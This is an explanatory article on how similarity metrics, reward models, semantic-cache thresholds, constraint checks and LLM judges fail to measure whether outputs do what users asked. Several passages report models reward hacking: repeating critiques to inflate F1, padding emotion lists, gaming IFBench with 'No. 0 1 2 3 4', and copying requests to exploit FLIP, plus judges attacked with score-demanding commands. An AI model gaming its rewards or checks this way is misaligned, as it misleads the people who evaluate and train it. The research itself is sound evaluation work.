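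When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for recall, the share of the human critique's points that the model covered, the models learned to write a great many critiques. This raised the reward but worsened their benchmark results. Wang and colleagues then switched to F1, which also penalises irrelevant points. Late in a longer training run, a model started repeating identical critiques. Its answers became extremely long, and its similarity reward kept rising while it chose the better answer less often.

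Repetition can raise F1. Suppose the human critique makes two points, and the model makes one of them along with two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. Wang and colleagues gave the extra reward only if F1 was above 0.5, so this critique does not receive it. If the model states its one relevant point four times and the scorer counts each repetition as a match, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57. The critique now receives the reward, although it makes no new points. BLEU's clipping prevents repeated words from raising the score in this way. Wang and colleagues responded to the problem by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

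*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that names the emotions of people in videos. The reward groups words with related meanings, so that "joyful" can match "happy". It does not penalize extra synonyms, and each additional word increases the chance of matching the reference. The model therefore learned to produce long lists of emotion words.

They fixed this by penalizing length. One version multiplies the reward for an answer longer than the reference by the ratio of the reference's word count to the answer's, so a list twice as long as the reference has its reward halved. The lists became short again, and the test score fell only from 68.4 to 67.8. The fix was simple because the researchers could see what was wrong, and a list of twenty emotions is easier to notice than a fluent paragraph that performs the wrong task.

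Chang and colleagues found no sign of such tricks in the BLEU-trained models. More than a quarter of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers began with "Certainly!", but BLEU can hardly have rewarded this, because under 1% of the references contained the word. However, Chang and colleagues trained for only one pass over 5,000 requests, and Wang and colleagues' model started repeating itself only in a longer run, so longer training on BLEU might give a different result.

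### Reward models and metrics as one kind of tool

Reward models have similar faults. The reward model in Li and colleagues' experiment gave higher rewards to longer answers, and by step 60 the model in training was writing answers of the maximum length allowed. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers highest, but people rated them well below those of the untrained model.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are essentially the same kind of tool. Both take a model's output and return a score that should match human judgment. Developers use metrics to measure how good a model is and reward models to improve it. Both can depend on features that tend to accompany quality but don't constitute it, such as length, style or a confident tone.

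In the 2010s, researchers encountered reward hacking when translation and summarization models trained to maximize BLEU and ROUGE scores produced disfluent text that scored highly. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem. Later papers on reward models seldom draw on this work. Gehrmann analysed citations in papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% went from one field to the other.

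To show why this separation is a problem, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. The task was to pick the better of two translations. CometKiwi was right 86% of the time for translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% of the time for translations from English into German, compared with 61%. GPT-4o did better on translations into English, by 12 percentage points from German and 18 from Chinese. CometKiwi was therefore worth including in the comparison, but these results don't show that it is generally better.

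In another test, language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. Their correlation with human judgments was at most 0.50, while an older model trained on similar data reached 0.59. A specialised measure can therefore beat a general one on the task it was trained for.

The argument for shared faults is convincing, but the two kinds of tool also use different inputs. A typical reward model's input includes the request, so it can in principle detect that the user asked for a pause and got a cancellation. BLEU can't, but it uses a reference containing facts that a reward model may lack. This could be why combining them worked better in Chang and colleagues' first experiment.

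Gehrmann also advises against using the same score for training and evaluation, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the 2025 translation contest, some systems generated many candidate translations and submitted the one that scored best on a metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour such systems, so the organisers based the official ranking on human ratings.

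When Lavie and colleagues left these systems out, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of the systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.77. This doesn't make BLEU the better metric, because contestants now mostly optimise for metrics like COMET, and optimising for BLEU would presumably make BLEU less reliable in the same way. A developer who trains a model on BLEU therefore needs another measure to tell whether the model has improved.

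## Similarity thresholds in deployed systems and current research

A developer can read a model's outputs before trusting its BLEU score, but in a semantic cache the similarity score itself decides which answer a user gets. The cache stores past requests together with the answers a language model gave to them. When a new request $q$ arrives, an encoder $E$ computes its embedding, and the cache looks for the stored request $k$ with the closest one. It returns the old answer if

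$$\cos(E(q), E(k)) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, and the cache stores it. Returning an old answer, known as a hit, is faster and cheaper than generating a new one. AWS Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba's Higress all use semantic caches, according to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*.

A false hit occurs when a semantic cache returns an answer stored for a different request. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription", which have very similar embeddings. If one customer has asked how to cancel, the next customer, who only wants to pause, may get clear and accurate instructions for cancelling.

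Caches compare two requests, while BERTScore and BLEU compare an output with a reference answer, so a cache's rate of false hits is not an error rate for those metrics. It does test a related assumption, that people whose requests have similar embeddings want the same thing. Unlike the experiments with small edits, it is also based on requests that people actually made.

Zhang and colleagues count a hit as valid only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new request, including its facts, constraints and instructions. Even two identical requests can produce an invalid hit. If both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, the second user gets the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues add that no threshold can help when an unsuitable request scores higher than a suitable one, just as Output A scored higher than Output B.

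### False hits on 210,000 requests

Xin and Abouelseoud ran two public benchmarks through an initially empty cache. One consists of 60,000 chat requests based on logs from LM Arena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, with up to 23 paraphrases of each question. The other consists of 150,000 web search queries. Labels show which requests are equivalent, and a hit counted as correct if the new request and the stored one had the same label. All percentages in the table are shares of all requests:

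| Threshold | Chat: answered from cache | Chat: wrong answer | Search: answered from cache | Search: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At the loosest threshold, 40% of the cached answers to search queries were wrong. The chat benchmark had fewer errors even though almost every request passed the threshold, probably because most requests had a paraphrase in the data. Real traffic may contain far fewer paraphrases. The two benchmarks also use different encoders, so a similarity score of 0.80 in one is not equivalent to 0.80 in the other.

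The closest stored request often had the wrong label, including for 44,511 of the search queries where it scored between 0.80 and 0.97. In 19% of those 44,511 cases, a stored request with the right label ranked second to fifth and also scored at least 0.80.

### Checking a match before using it

Xin and Abouelseoud then added a verifier, a second model that reads the new request and the stored answer together. The cache still used matches scoring above 0.97 without checking them and rejected those below a lower threshold. The verifier decided whether to use matches in the "gray zone" between the two thresholds.

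A verifier can avoid errors simply by rejecting more matches, so the researchers compared it with a plain threshold at the same error rate. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of requests the cache could answer with the verifier. It includes a third dataset of 60,000 questions from Quora.

| Verifier | Chat | Search | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, best setting | +20.6 | +27.9 | +11.3 |
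| Off-the-shelf, range over six settings | +0.9 to +3.1 | −1.7 to 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned, best of six settings | +6.9 | +2.3 | +0.9 |

The perfect verifier looked up the label, so its figures show the largest possible gain. The off-the-shelf verifier was a small model trained to judge whether a passage answers a web search. It did worse than similarity alone on search queries, so a check that reads the request is not necessarily better than a similarity score. Among the 5% of gray-zone matches that each method ranked highest, 73% were correct for similarity and 68% for the verifier.

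After fine-tuning on labelled matches from each dataset, the same verifier outperformed the plain threshold at all 18 settings tested. It still captured only a third of the possible gain on chat requests and less than a tenth on the other two datasets. Xin sells a cache-verification service, which is a reason to read the positive results with some care, but the paper also clearly reports where verification failed.

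One proposed shortcut was to reject a match whenever the main verbs differ, as "pause" and "cancel" do. This rule can't distinguish "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". Among matches with the same verb, the verifier was worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than it was overall. This is expected, because removing the easy errors leaves harder ones. Xin and Abouelseoud regard the result as refuting the idea, but it doesn't show that using the rule and the verifier together would serve more wrong answers.

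#### Customer-support messages

They also used about 90,000 messages that customers sent to Amazon and Comcast on Twitter between 2014 and 2017. Nobody had labelled which messages asked for the same thing, so they counted two messages as equivalent if the company's replies were nearly identical, using a cosine threshold of 0.92. This replaces one similarity threshold with another. A standard reply such as "Please send us a private message" can follow different complaints, and two equally suitable replies may be worded differently.

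By this standard, only 1.0–1.5% of the gray-zone matches in the Amazon messages were reusable. For Comcast, the share was 1.0% in the earlier messages and 5.2% in the later ones.

AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well a score separates good matches from bad ones, and is the same as the AUROC that Frias used. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good match scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Fine-tuning raised the verifier's AUC from 0.67 to 0.72 for Amazon but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68 for Comcast.

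Xin and Abouelseoud blame the change in Comcast's share of reusable answers. But a change in the share alone doesn't affect a given verifier's AUC, because the AUC compares one good match with one bad one. The small number of reusable answers may be a simpler explanation, since one percent of the 2,579 Comcast training examples is only about 26. The Amazon result is also uncertain, because its test data contained about 19 reusable answers.

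### Label errors

The benchmark labels show whether two questions belong to the same group, which isn't quite the same as whether one answer would do for both, so Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check samples without seeing the labels. The person reviewed 75 matches with similarity above 0.97 that were marked as wrong in the benchmark but classified as the same question by a language model, and found the stored answer usable without changes in 66 of them. One of the supposed errors was matching "citi double cash credit card login" with "citi double cash login credit card".

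From this check, they estimate that 81–88% of the supposed errors above 0.97 were not errors. For chat requests at a threshold of 0.97, this lowers the error rate from 5.2% to about 1%. In the gray zone, the person found that 12% of the supposed errors on chat requests and 40% of those on search queries were reusable. Of the gray-zone matches labeled correct, 4% on chat requests and 12% on search queries were not usable.

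These figures allow a rough correction of the 34.3% for search queries. About 12% of the supposed errors above 0.97 remain, as do 60% of those below it, and 12% of the gray-zone matches labelled as correct become errors:

$$0.12 \cdot 4.7 + 0.60 \cdot 29.6 + 0.12 \cdot 27.9 \approx 22$$

The same calculation for chat requests gives about 7% instead of 11.4%. Both results are rough because the gray-zone shares come from only 25 matches of each kind per dataset. But even 22% is a high rate of wrong answers for a service people rely on.

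The correction changed the comparisons between verifiers and thresholds at the same error rate by at most about 0.2 points. However, Xin and Abouelseoud withdrew their claim that the off-the-shelf verifier's advantage on chat requests grew when it also checked matches between 0.97 and 0.99. In the first analysis, the extra checks seemed to raise that advantage from 1.4 to 5.2 points. After the correction, the advantage became a loss of 1.2 points, because most of the answers the verifier rejected in that range had been good.

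### The same words in different conversations

Both benchmarks contain only single requests. For conversations, Xin and Abouelseoud cite Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), who found in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* that embedding distance is a poor guide to which answers a cache can reuse. Atalar's team matched follow-up messages (any message after the first) with the closest ones from other conversations, using an embedding that weighted the message at 0.7 and the conversation before it at 0.3. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the other conversation's reply would have been acceptable.

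They also trained a model to predict the judge's verdict from more information, including the two messages, the two conversation histories and the stored reply. The last two columns show the share of follow-ups each method could answer acceptably if at least 80% of the replies it reused had to be acceptable:

| Conversations | AUC, distance | AUC, trained model | Answered, distance | Answered, trained model |
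|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Cinema tickets | 0.74 | 0.89 | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| Maths tutoring | 0.67 | 0.75 | 20.5% | 15.5% |
| Questions about documents | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.0% | 22.3% |
| Customer service | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.0% | 13.9% |

An AUC of 0.62 means that an unacceptable match was closer than an acceptable one in 38% of comparisons. The trained model had a higher AUC than distance everywhere. At the 80% standard, it answered fewer tutoring messages than distance did, but the margins of error overlap.

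Some follow-ups were word for word the same. "Yes, that's right" can confirm any film, cinema and time. When two messages were identical but the conversations differed, the reply from one conversation was acceptable in the other only 45% of the time for cinema tickets and 22% for tutoring. These are real cases of the problem in the example of the two managers with the same request, and no encoder that reads only the message can tell them apart.

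Atalar and colleagues then simulated whole caches. They used part of the data to tune a method based on Amazon's ElastiCache, which compares embeddings of the recent messages. With no limit on cache size, the method answered 27% of the messages about cinema tickets from the cache, and 84% of those replies were acceptable. On the tutoring conversations, it answered 92% of messages from the cache, but only 48% of those replies were acceptable.

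Their own method, which estimates the risk of each reuse, had the lowest total cost, counting both the expense of new answers and a penalty for each unacceptable reply. But with room for 1,000 stored answers, it gave unacceptable replies to 8.2% of the ticket messages and 13.1% of the tutoring messages, compared with 3.6% and 0.3% for the ElastiCache method. Its savings on new answers outweighed the added penalties. That result depends on the size of the penalty, which was equal to the price of generating one expensive answer. A customer who ended up with tickets for the wrong evening would probably set it much higher.

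### Questions about company data

Changing one detail of a business question can change the correct answer. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that answers employees' questions from databases and slide decks. It reports that a question about monthly active users in the first quarter of 2024 and the same question about 2025 often have a cosine similarity above 0.95. A cache that treats the two as the same question returns a real figure for the wrong year, and nothing in the answer would make the employee suspect an error.

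They found four ways in which questions with similar embeddings needed different answers:

- **Changed entity:** the question names a different measure, region or period.
- **Changed intent:** one person wants a single figure, and another wants a comparison or a trend.
- **Reversed direction:** one question is about growth in revenue, and the other is about a decline.
- **Expired answer:** the question asks for "current" or "latest" data, and the stored answer is out of date.

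An expired answer can be wrong even when the same person asks the identical question again. Their cache therefore uses similarity only as a first filter. It then checks the entities, the intent, the direction and the age of the answer, and generates a new answer if any check fails.

Rathore and colleagues tested the cache with 54 paraphrases that should have produced a hit and 146 questions that should not. The similarity filter passed all 146 questions, and the later checks rejected every one. The cache answered 47 of the paraphrases. The similarity filter rejected the other seven, so all 146 wrong matches had scored higher than seven correct ones. With the similarity filter alone, 47 of 193 hits would have been correct, or 24%.

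The researchers deliberately collected questions that fool embeddings, so neither the 24% nor the absence of false hits is evidence about ordinary traffic. They also did not run an existing cache, such as the open-source GPTCache, for comparison.

### Prompts that follow a template

Automated agents often send prompts that differ only in one slot, such as "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon" and "buy a USB-C cable from Amazon". In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 shopping prompts of this kind for each of two tests. The wording was always the same in one test and varied slightly in the other. The correct output was the item's name and the price limit.

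With a threshold of 0.95, GPTCache returned a stored answer for 91% of the prompts in the first test and 89% in the second. All of these answers were necessarily wrong, because no prompt occurred twice and each needed its own answer. The more informative result is that, even at this strict threshold, about nine in ten prompts matched a stored prompt for a different purchase.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed caching a small program instead of an answer. Their method groups similar prompts by their embeddings, and a language model writes a program that copies the part that changes between prompts into the output. The program runs only if a new prompt matches a text pattern. The cache answered 98% of the prompts with fixed wording, and 98% of those answers were correct. With varied wording, it answered 84%, and 92% of those answers were correct. In one error, a user wrote "want a wireless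 headphone. need it in black", and the program returned "it in black" as the item.

The researchers consider ordinary semantic caching more effective for free-form chat, where prompts don't follow a template. This is plausible for common questions that many people word differently. But Atalar and colleagues found that no cache they tested could safely answer more than 1–2% of follow-up messages in open-ended chat with a response from another conversation.

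### BERTScore as a measure of quality

Researchers still use similarity scores as their main evidence that a change to a system did no harm. In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Chokshi (2026) tested ways of shortening prompts to make them cheaper, such as deleting polite phrases and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). GPT-4o-mini answered 1,242 prompts in 15 versions each. Chokshi then scored how similar each answer was to the model's answer to the original prompt. The strongest compression removed 40.3% of the tokens, with a BERTScore of 0.876. Deleting only stopwords removed 29.6%, with a score of 0.913.

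These scores can rank the methods, and they showed that strong compression did consistently worse on tests of common sense. It is harder to judge whether 0.876 is good enough, because unrelated texts averaged 0.82 in Nikiema and colleagues' experiment, though scores depend on the underlying model. The comparison also treats the model's original answer as the reference, so a compressed prompt gets full credit for reproducing a mistake and loses credit if it leads to a better answer.

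Chokshi recognised that deleting a small word can reverse a request, so he protected "not", "no", "never" and question words from deletion. But the standard stopword list also contains "their", "until", "they" and "do". Removing these would shorten the magazine manager's "Stop their deliveries until they do" to "Stop deliveries", which turns a pause into something closer to a cancellation. The model's answer to the shortened prompt could still share most of its words with the original answer. Two hundred of the prompts come from collections of maths problems and multiple-choice questions, so for those one can more directly count how many answers are still correct.

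Chokshi notes that BLEU agrees only loosely with human judgments of paraphrased outputs, but reports it for comparison with earlier work. That is a fair reason to include the score, but it doesn't make BLEU a measure of quality. Chokshi also asks which combination of methods saves the most tokens while keeping output similarity above a fixed minimum. A developer who wants to use such a minimum first needs to know how often answers above it fail the user.

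### Retrieval and diversity

Similarity works well for finding candidates that a later step will check. PayPal's system scored 39.7% on a 500-question test when it searched for slides by listed entities, such as products and regions. Adding embedding search raised the score to 67.8%, the largest single improvement. Rathore and colleagues explain that a question such as "what drove the decline" seldom contains the words on the slide that answers it. A keyword index added another 10.5 points, mainly because it finds exact abbreviations that embeddings handle poorly.

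An irrelevant slide among forty candidates does little harm in such a search, because later steps rank the candidates and a language model reads the best ones before answering. A missing slide does more harm because no later step can recover it, which favours a loose threshold. In a cache that returns the closest match directly, a wrong match does more harm because it reaches the user, while a missed match only means generating a new answer. The improved caches therefore use embeddings only to find a candidate, then apply other checks before they return it.

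Similarity is also a natural way to measure diversity, because there the question really is how alike several texts are. For $n$ outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, a simple measure is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(E(y_i), E(y_j))$$

Suppose a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and three of the five are rewordings of "take a course". If those three have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and every other pair has 0.3, $D$ is 0.52. If all five ideas were distinct and every pair had a cosine of 0.3, $D$ would be 0.70. Computing $D$ requires no reference answer, and repeating an idea in different words correctly lowers it.

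Rathore and colleagues used a similar idea to filter about 4,000 practice questions that language models had written for training part of their system. They removed near-duplicates using a text-similarity threshold of 0.85. Such a filter may delete a question about 2025 because it resembles one about 2024, but losing a training example is less serious than giving a colleague a wrong answer.

Five irrelevant suggestions could have a higher $D$ than five useful ones, so a developer who rewards a model for diversity needs a separate check that each output does what the user asked.

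## Tests of measures that read the request

A measure can only show whether an output does what the user asked if it takes the request as an input, which similarity metrics don't. If that is their main fault, measures that read the request should do better. The results so far are mixed. An LLM judge detected twice as many mistranslated theorems as BLEU did, but an off-the-shelf verifier was worse than plain cosine similarity at identifying reusable answers to web searches.

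Evaluators can take the request into account in four ways. They can write programs that check its stated conditions, such as a word limit. They can write a rubric that lists what a good answer to the request must do. They can show the request and the output to an LLM judge. Or they can have a model guess the request from the output, then compare the guess with the real request.

### Checking constraints with code

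A constraint check is a program that tests one stated condition, such as "write in fewer than 400 words". It needs no reference answer and accepts any wording that meets the condition. IFEval, a widely used collection, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, according to *The Compliance Gap* (2026). Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to the constraints in existing tests and did poorly on unfamiliar ones, so they wrote 58 new types of constraint for a harder test, IFBench.

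Constraint checks can rank models much as people do. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared the rankings of 23 models on IFEval with their style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 0.919 with IFEval's more lenient grading. That is surprisingly high for a test that mostly concerns format, but it compares whole models. A more capable model is usually better at both counting words and answering questions, so the correlation doesn't show that a particular output that passes a check also answers the request.

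Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found outputs that passed IFBench's check without answering the request. IFBench adds a constraint to an ordinary task, and its program checks only the constraint. When one constraint required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Without the constraint, the same model had given a proper explanation. A panel of three LLM judges rated the explanation 9.33 out of 10 and the five-number response 2.00.

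Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the check leaves out. With $x$ for the task, $c$ for the constraints and $y$ for the output,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The check is a proxy for the first factor, the probability that the output satisfies the constraints. It doesn't measure the second, which is how likely the output would be as a response to the task alone. The five numbers satisfy the constraints but would be a very unlikely response to the task alone.

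They then trained five small model setups with the checks as the reward. They also tested CALIF, their own method for bringing back the missing factor:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for passing the checks | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF uses the original model to calculate how probable each output is given the task alone. An output that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus if its probability lies between those of two answers the original model wrote, one with the constraints and one without. An output more probable than the unconstrained answer earns nothing. This upper limit is necessary because models can make text more probable by repeating themselves. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability without a limit, one model's average output grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and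 its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

An LLM judge rated quality in these experiments, and the smallest model's outputs shrank from 485 to 152 tokens when it trained on the checks, so part of the drop from 4.51 to 2.96 may reflect a bias toward longer answers. Poor answers can also pass the checks without such training. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that telling two small models to avoid commas, bullet points or the word "the" made their answers much worse. The models followed such bans about 95% of the time, so most of the bad answers would have passed a constraint check.

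Checks also contain mistakes. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), a rule-based checker gave the right verdict on only 114 of 176 items. The two auditors who reviewed it disagreed with each other on some items, largely because some conventions were unsettled, such as whether punctuation counts toward a length limit. After corrections, the checker was right on 173 of the same 176 items. Because these items had exposed the faults, the result shows that the faults were easy to repair, but not how well the checker would do on new outputs.

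Many conditions leave no evidence in the text for a program to check. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. A report from an agent that followed it may look the same as one from an agent that didn't. Other conditions depend on meaning. A program can confirm that the instruction to the billing team has fewer than 50 words, but it would need a list of every suitable phrase to detect that "put on hold" keeps the customers.

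*VerIF* (2025) recommends using code to check conditions such as length and keywords and a language model to check conditions such as style, because each was more accurate on those conditions in its tests. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used the same division, with GPT-4o-mini judging the conditions that depend on meaning. On 250 responses, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human experts was about 0.82, compared with 0.94 between two experts.

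### Rubrics for a single request

A rubric for the magazine manager's request could list five conditions that the instruction to the billing team must meet, such as keeping the accounts open. Output B, which puts the late payers on hold, meets all five in its own words, while Output A, the cancellation, fails one. Averaging the five verdicts would still give Output A a score of 0.8, so the evaluator also has to decide that one failure is enough to reject it.

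Rubrics help most when someone writes them for the specific request. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at telling good responses from bad ones when they used request-specific rubrics written by people than when they used coarser rubrics or none. Language models working without examples wrote sensible but generic rubrics. A generic criterion such as "the instruction is clear and complete" would not catch the cancellation.

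Evaluators usually have an LLM judge apply the rubric. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared LLM judges with people on 2,593 criteria for research reports written by AI agents. When each criterion was marked either met or not met, agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1, was 0.72–0.76. The best agreement between people was at least 12 points higher. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

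When the judges could also give partial credit, agreement fell to 0.53–0.57. The researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grading more informative. Part of the fall comes from the measure, though, because adding a third verdict lowers the agreement expected by chance. Random verdicts would score about 0.50 with two equally common options and 0.33 with three.

In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, an LLM judge came closer to human verdicts. Five people independently checked 480 rubric items, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 89.4% of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.78, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.83. One recurring disagreement was over agents that acknowledged a constraint in their final report but did not act on it. People consistently marked these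 agents as failing, while the judge was somewhat more lenient.

LLM judges are lenient in some tests and stricter than human experts in others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples. When the experts judged that an item failed the rubric, the LLM judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts overall. The paper suggests that the judges and experts treated partly fulfilled criteria differently. A developer therefore can't correct a judge's scores by always adding or subtracting the same amount.

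Judges are also much less accurate on harder items. *RubricEval* (2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on single criteria and sorted them into an easy and a hard set. GPT-4o, a popular judge in earlier tests, was right on only 56% of the hard set. Judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rewriting a rubric, without using any human labels, until several judges agreed on the verdicts. The clarified rubrics increased agreement among the judges but not their agreement with people. Judges can share a wrong reading, such as treating a cancellation as one way to stop deliveries.

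### LLM judges and human labels

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges recognise which of several outputs best follows an instruction. The test has 842 instructions, each with a checklist of constraints, and 6,011 outputs from 16 models. A program checked whether outputs met a constraint where one was available, and people checked the rest. One output counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. This rule avoids having to decide whether missing one constraint is worse than missing another.

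The table shows Kendall correlations with these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With the checklist, a judge decided whether the output met each constraint, and the output's score was the share it met. Without the checklist, the judge compared whole outputs.

| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not built the test | 0.755 | – |
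| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Best reward model | – | 0.133 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.609 means that about 80% of the pairs are in the right order, and 0.755 means about 88%. The best judge therefore made noticeably more mistakes than people did. Reward models, which learn from human preferences, scored very low, which suggests that predicting which answer people like is a different skill from checking whether an answer follows instructions.

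The judges were weakest at spotting violations. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 for constraints that the outputs met and 0.68 for constraints that they violated. The 0.91 is not far above the F1 of about 0.85 that a judge would get by approving everything. Outputs met 74.6% of the constraints, so such a judge would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of almost exactly 0.85 for constraints met and only 0.34 for violations.

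Judges did better on conditions about numbers and formats than on conditions about style or the user's situation. They were also less accurate at ranking the outputs of stronger models, whose mistakes are presumably fewer and less obvious. These judges date from 2025, so the strongest current models may do better, but the outputs to be judged have also improved.

#### Judges misled by polished answers

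In 2023, Zeng and colleagues introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. LLMBar's 419 pairs of outputs test whether a judge picks the one that follows the instruction when the other has misleading surface qualities. The paper showed that off-topic answers could easily mislead judges. Wen and colleagues report that strong models now come close to solving the test.

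Smaller judges still make many errors. In *VERA* (2026), judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored only 60% and 57% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where choosing at random would give 50%. A new training method raised their scores to 65% and 70%. Developers often prefer small judges for training because it requires scoring many outputs.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters. The judge gave 176 texts the higher of two ratings for following the instruction, while people gave them the lower one. Most of these texts merely elaborated on the instruction. For example, one text responded to "Explain a belief" by defining what a belief is. The judge rated this relevant, but the human raters evidently expected an explanation of a particular belief.

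The judge's reading is defensible, since a person could ask for a definition in those words. But when an instruction has two readings, a fluent text on the right subject often fits one of them and passes. Apart from these cases, the judge agreed with people about as well on instruction-following as on the other criteria.

A judge may also apply its own idea of a criterion instead of the evaluator's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on LLM judges, cites findings that this often happens even when the prompt defines the criterion. For example, if an evaluator asks only whether an instruction keeps the customers, the judge's verdict may also reflect the instruction's tone. GPT-4o recognised most negated sentences when it rated the similarity of edited texts, but it did not have to work out what a user wanted in that experiment.

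### Guessing the request from the output

In backward inference, the evaluating model does not see the request until it has guessed what the request was. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, developed a version called FLIP for small models, which are often poor judges. They argue that small models are better at writing a plausible text than at deciding whether an existing one is good. FLIP has three steps:

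1. A model receives only the output $y$ and the prompt "Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response."
2. It writes its guess, $x'$.
3. A program compares the guess with the real request $x$ and uses their similarity as the score.

The comparison is a simple word-overlap metric. The program removes capitals, punctuation and articles, counts the words that the two texts share, and calculates

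$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|x \cap x'|}{|x| + |x'|}$$

where $|x|$ and $|x'|$ are the numbers of words and $|x \cap x'|$ is the number they share. If a user asked which animal symbolises the United States and the output is about pandas, the model will probably guess that the question was about China. The guess then differs from the real question in the word that matters.

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on 1,313 items from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Each item has one good output and three worse ones, so random guessing gives 25%. The table compares FLIP with the best of three ways of using the same models as judges:

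| Type of item | FLIP, 13 small models | Judge, 13 small models | FLIP, 6 medium models | Judge, 6 medium models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% | 70.3% | 47.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9% | 20.0% | 27.9% | 32.9% |
| Precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 21.5% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% | 26.3% | 36.1% |

FLIP was very good at recognising outputs that stay on topic. With small models, it approached the scores of large commercial judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4's 76%. On the other three types, it was close to random guessing. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 79.6% for small models, is relative to judges that mostly did worse than chance. Judges could score below chance because Wang and colleagues counted ties and badly formatted verdicts as wrong.

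FLIP does poorly on facts because a wrong answer can still reveal the question. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the output names Sydney in a confident paragraph. A model can guess the question perfectly from that paragraph, so the wrong answer gets a full score. FLIP detects the panda error only because that error changes the question the output seems to answer. FLIP also needs enough text to infer the request, so Wang and colleagues left out items with one-word answers. They also left out unsafe requests that a model should refuse.

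FLIP is also useful as a reward in training. When Wang and colleagues used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters, the model scored about one point higher (out of 100) on average across five tests than when trained with an LLM judge the same size as FLIP's guessing model. Models could exploit FLIP by copying the request into their output. When the researchers inserted paraphrased requests into bad outputs, FLIP became less accurate, but it remained more accurate than LLM judges attacked with commands to award the highest score.

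#### Why word overlap worked at the last step

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of comparing the guess with the real request. These are the average results on RewardBench 2 with four small models making the guesses:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
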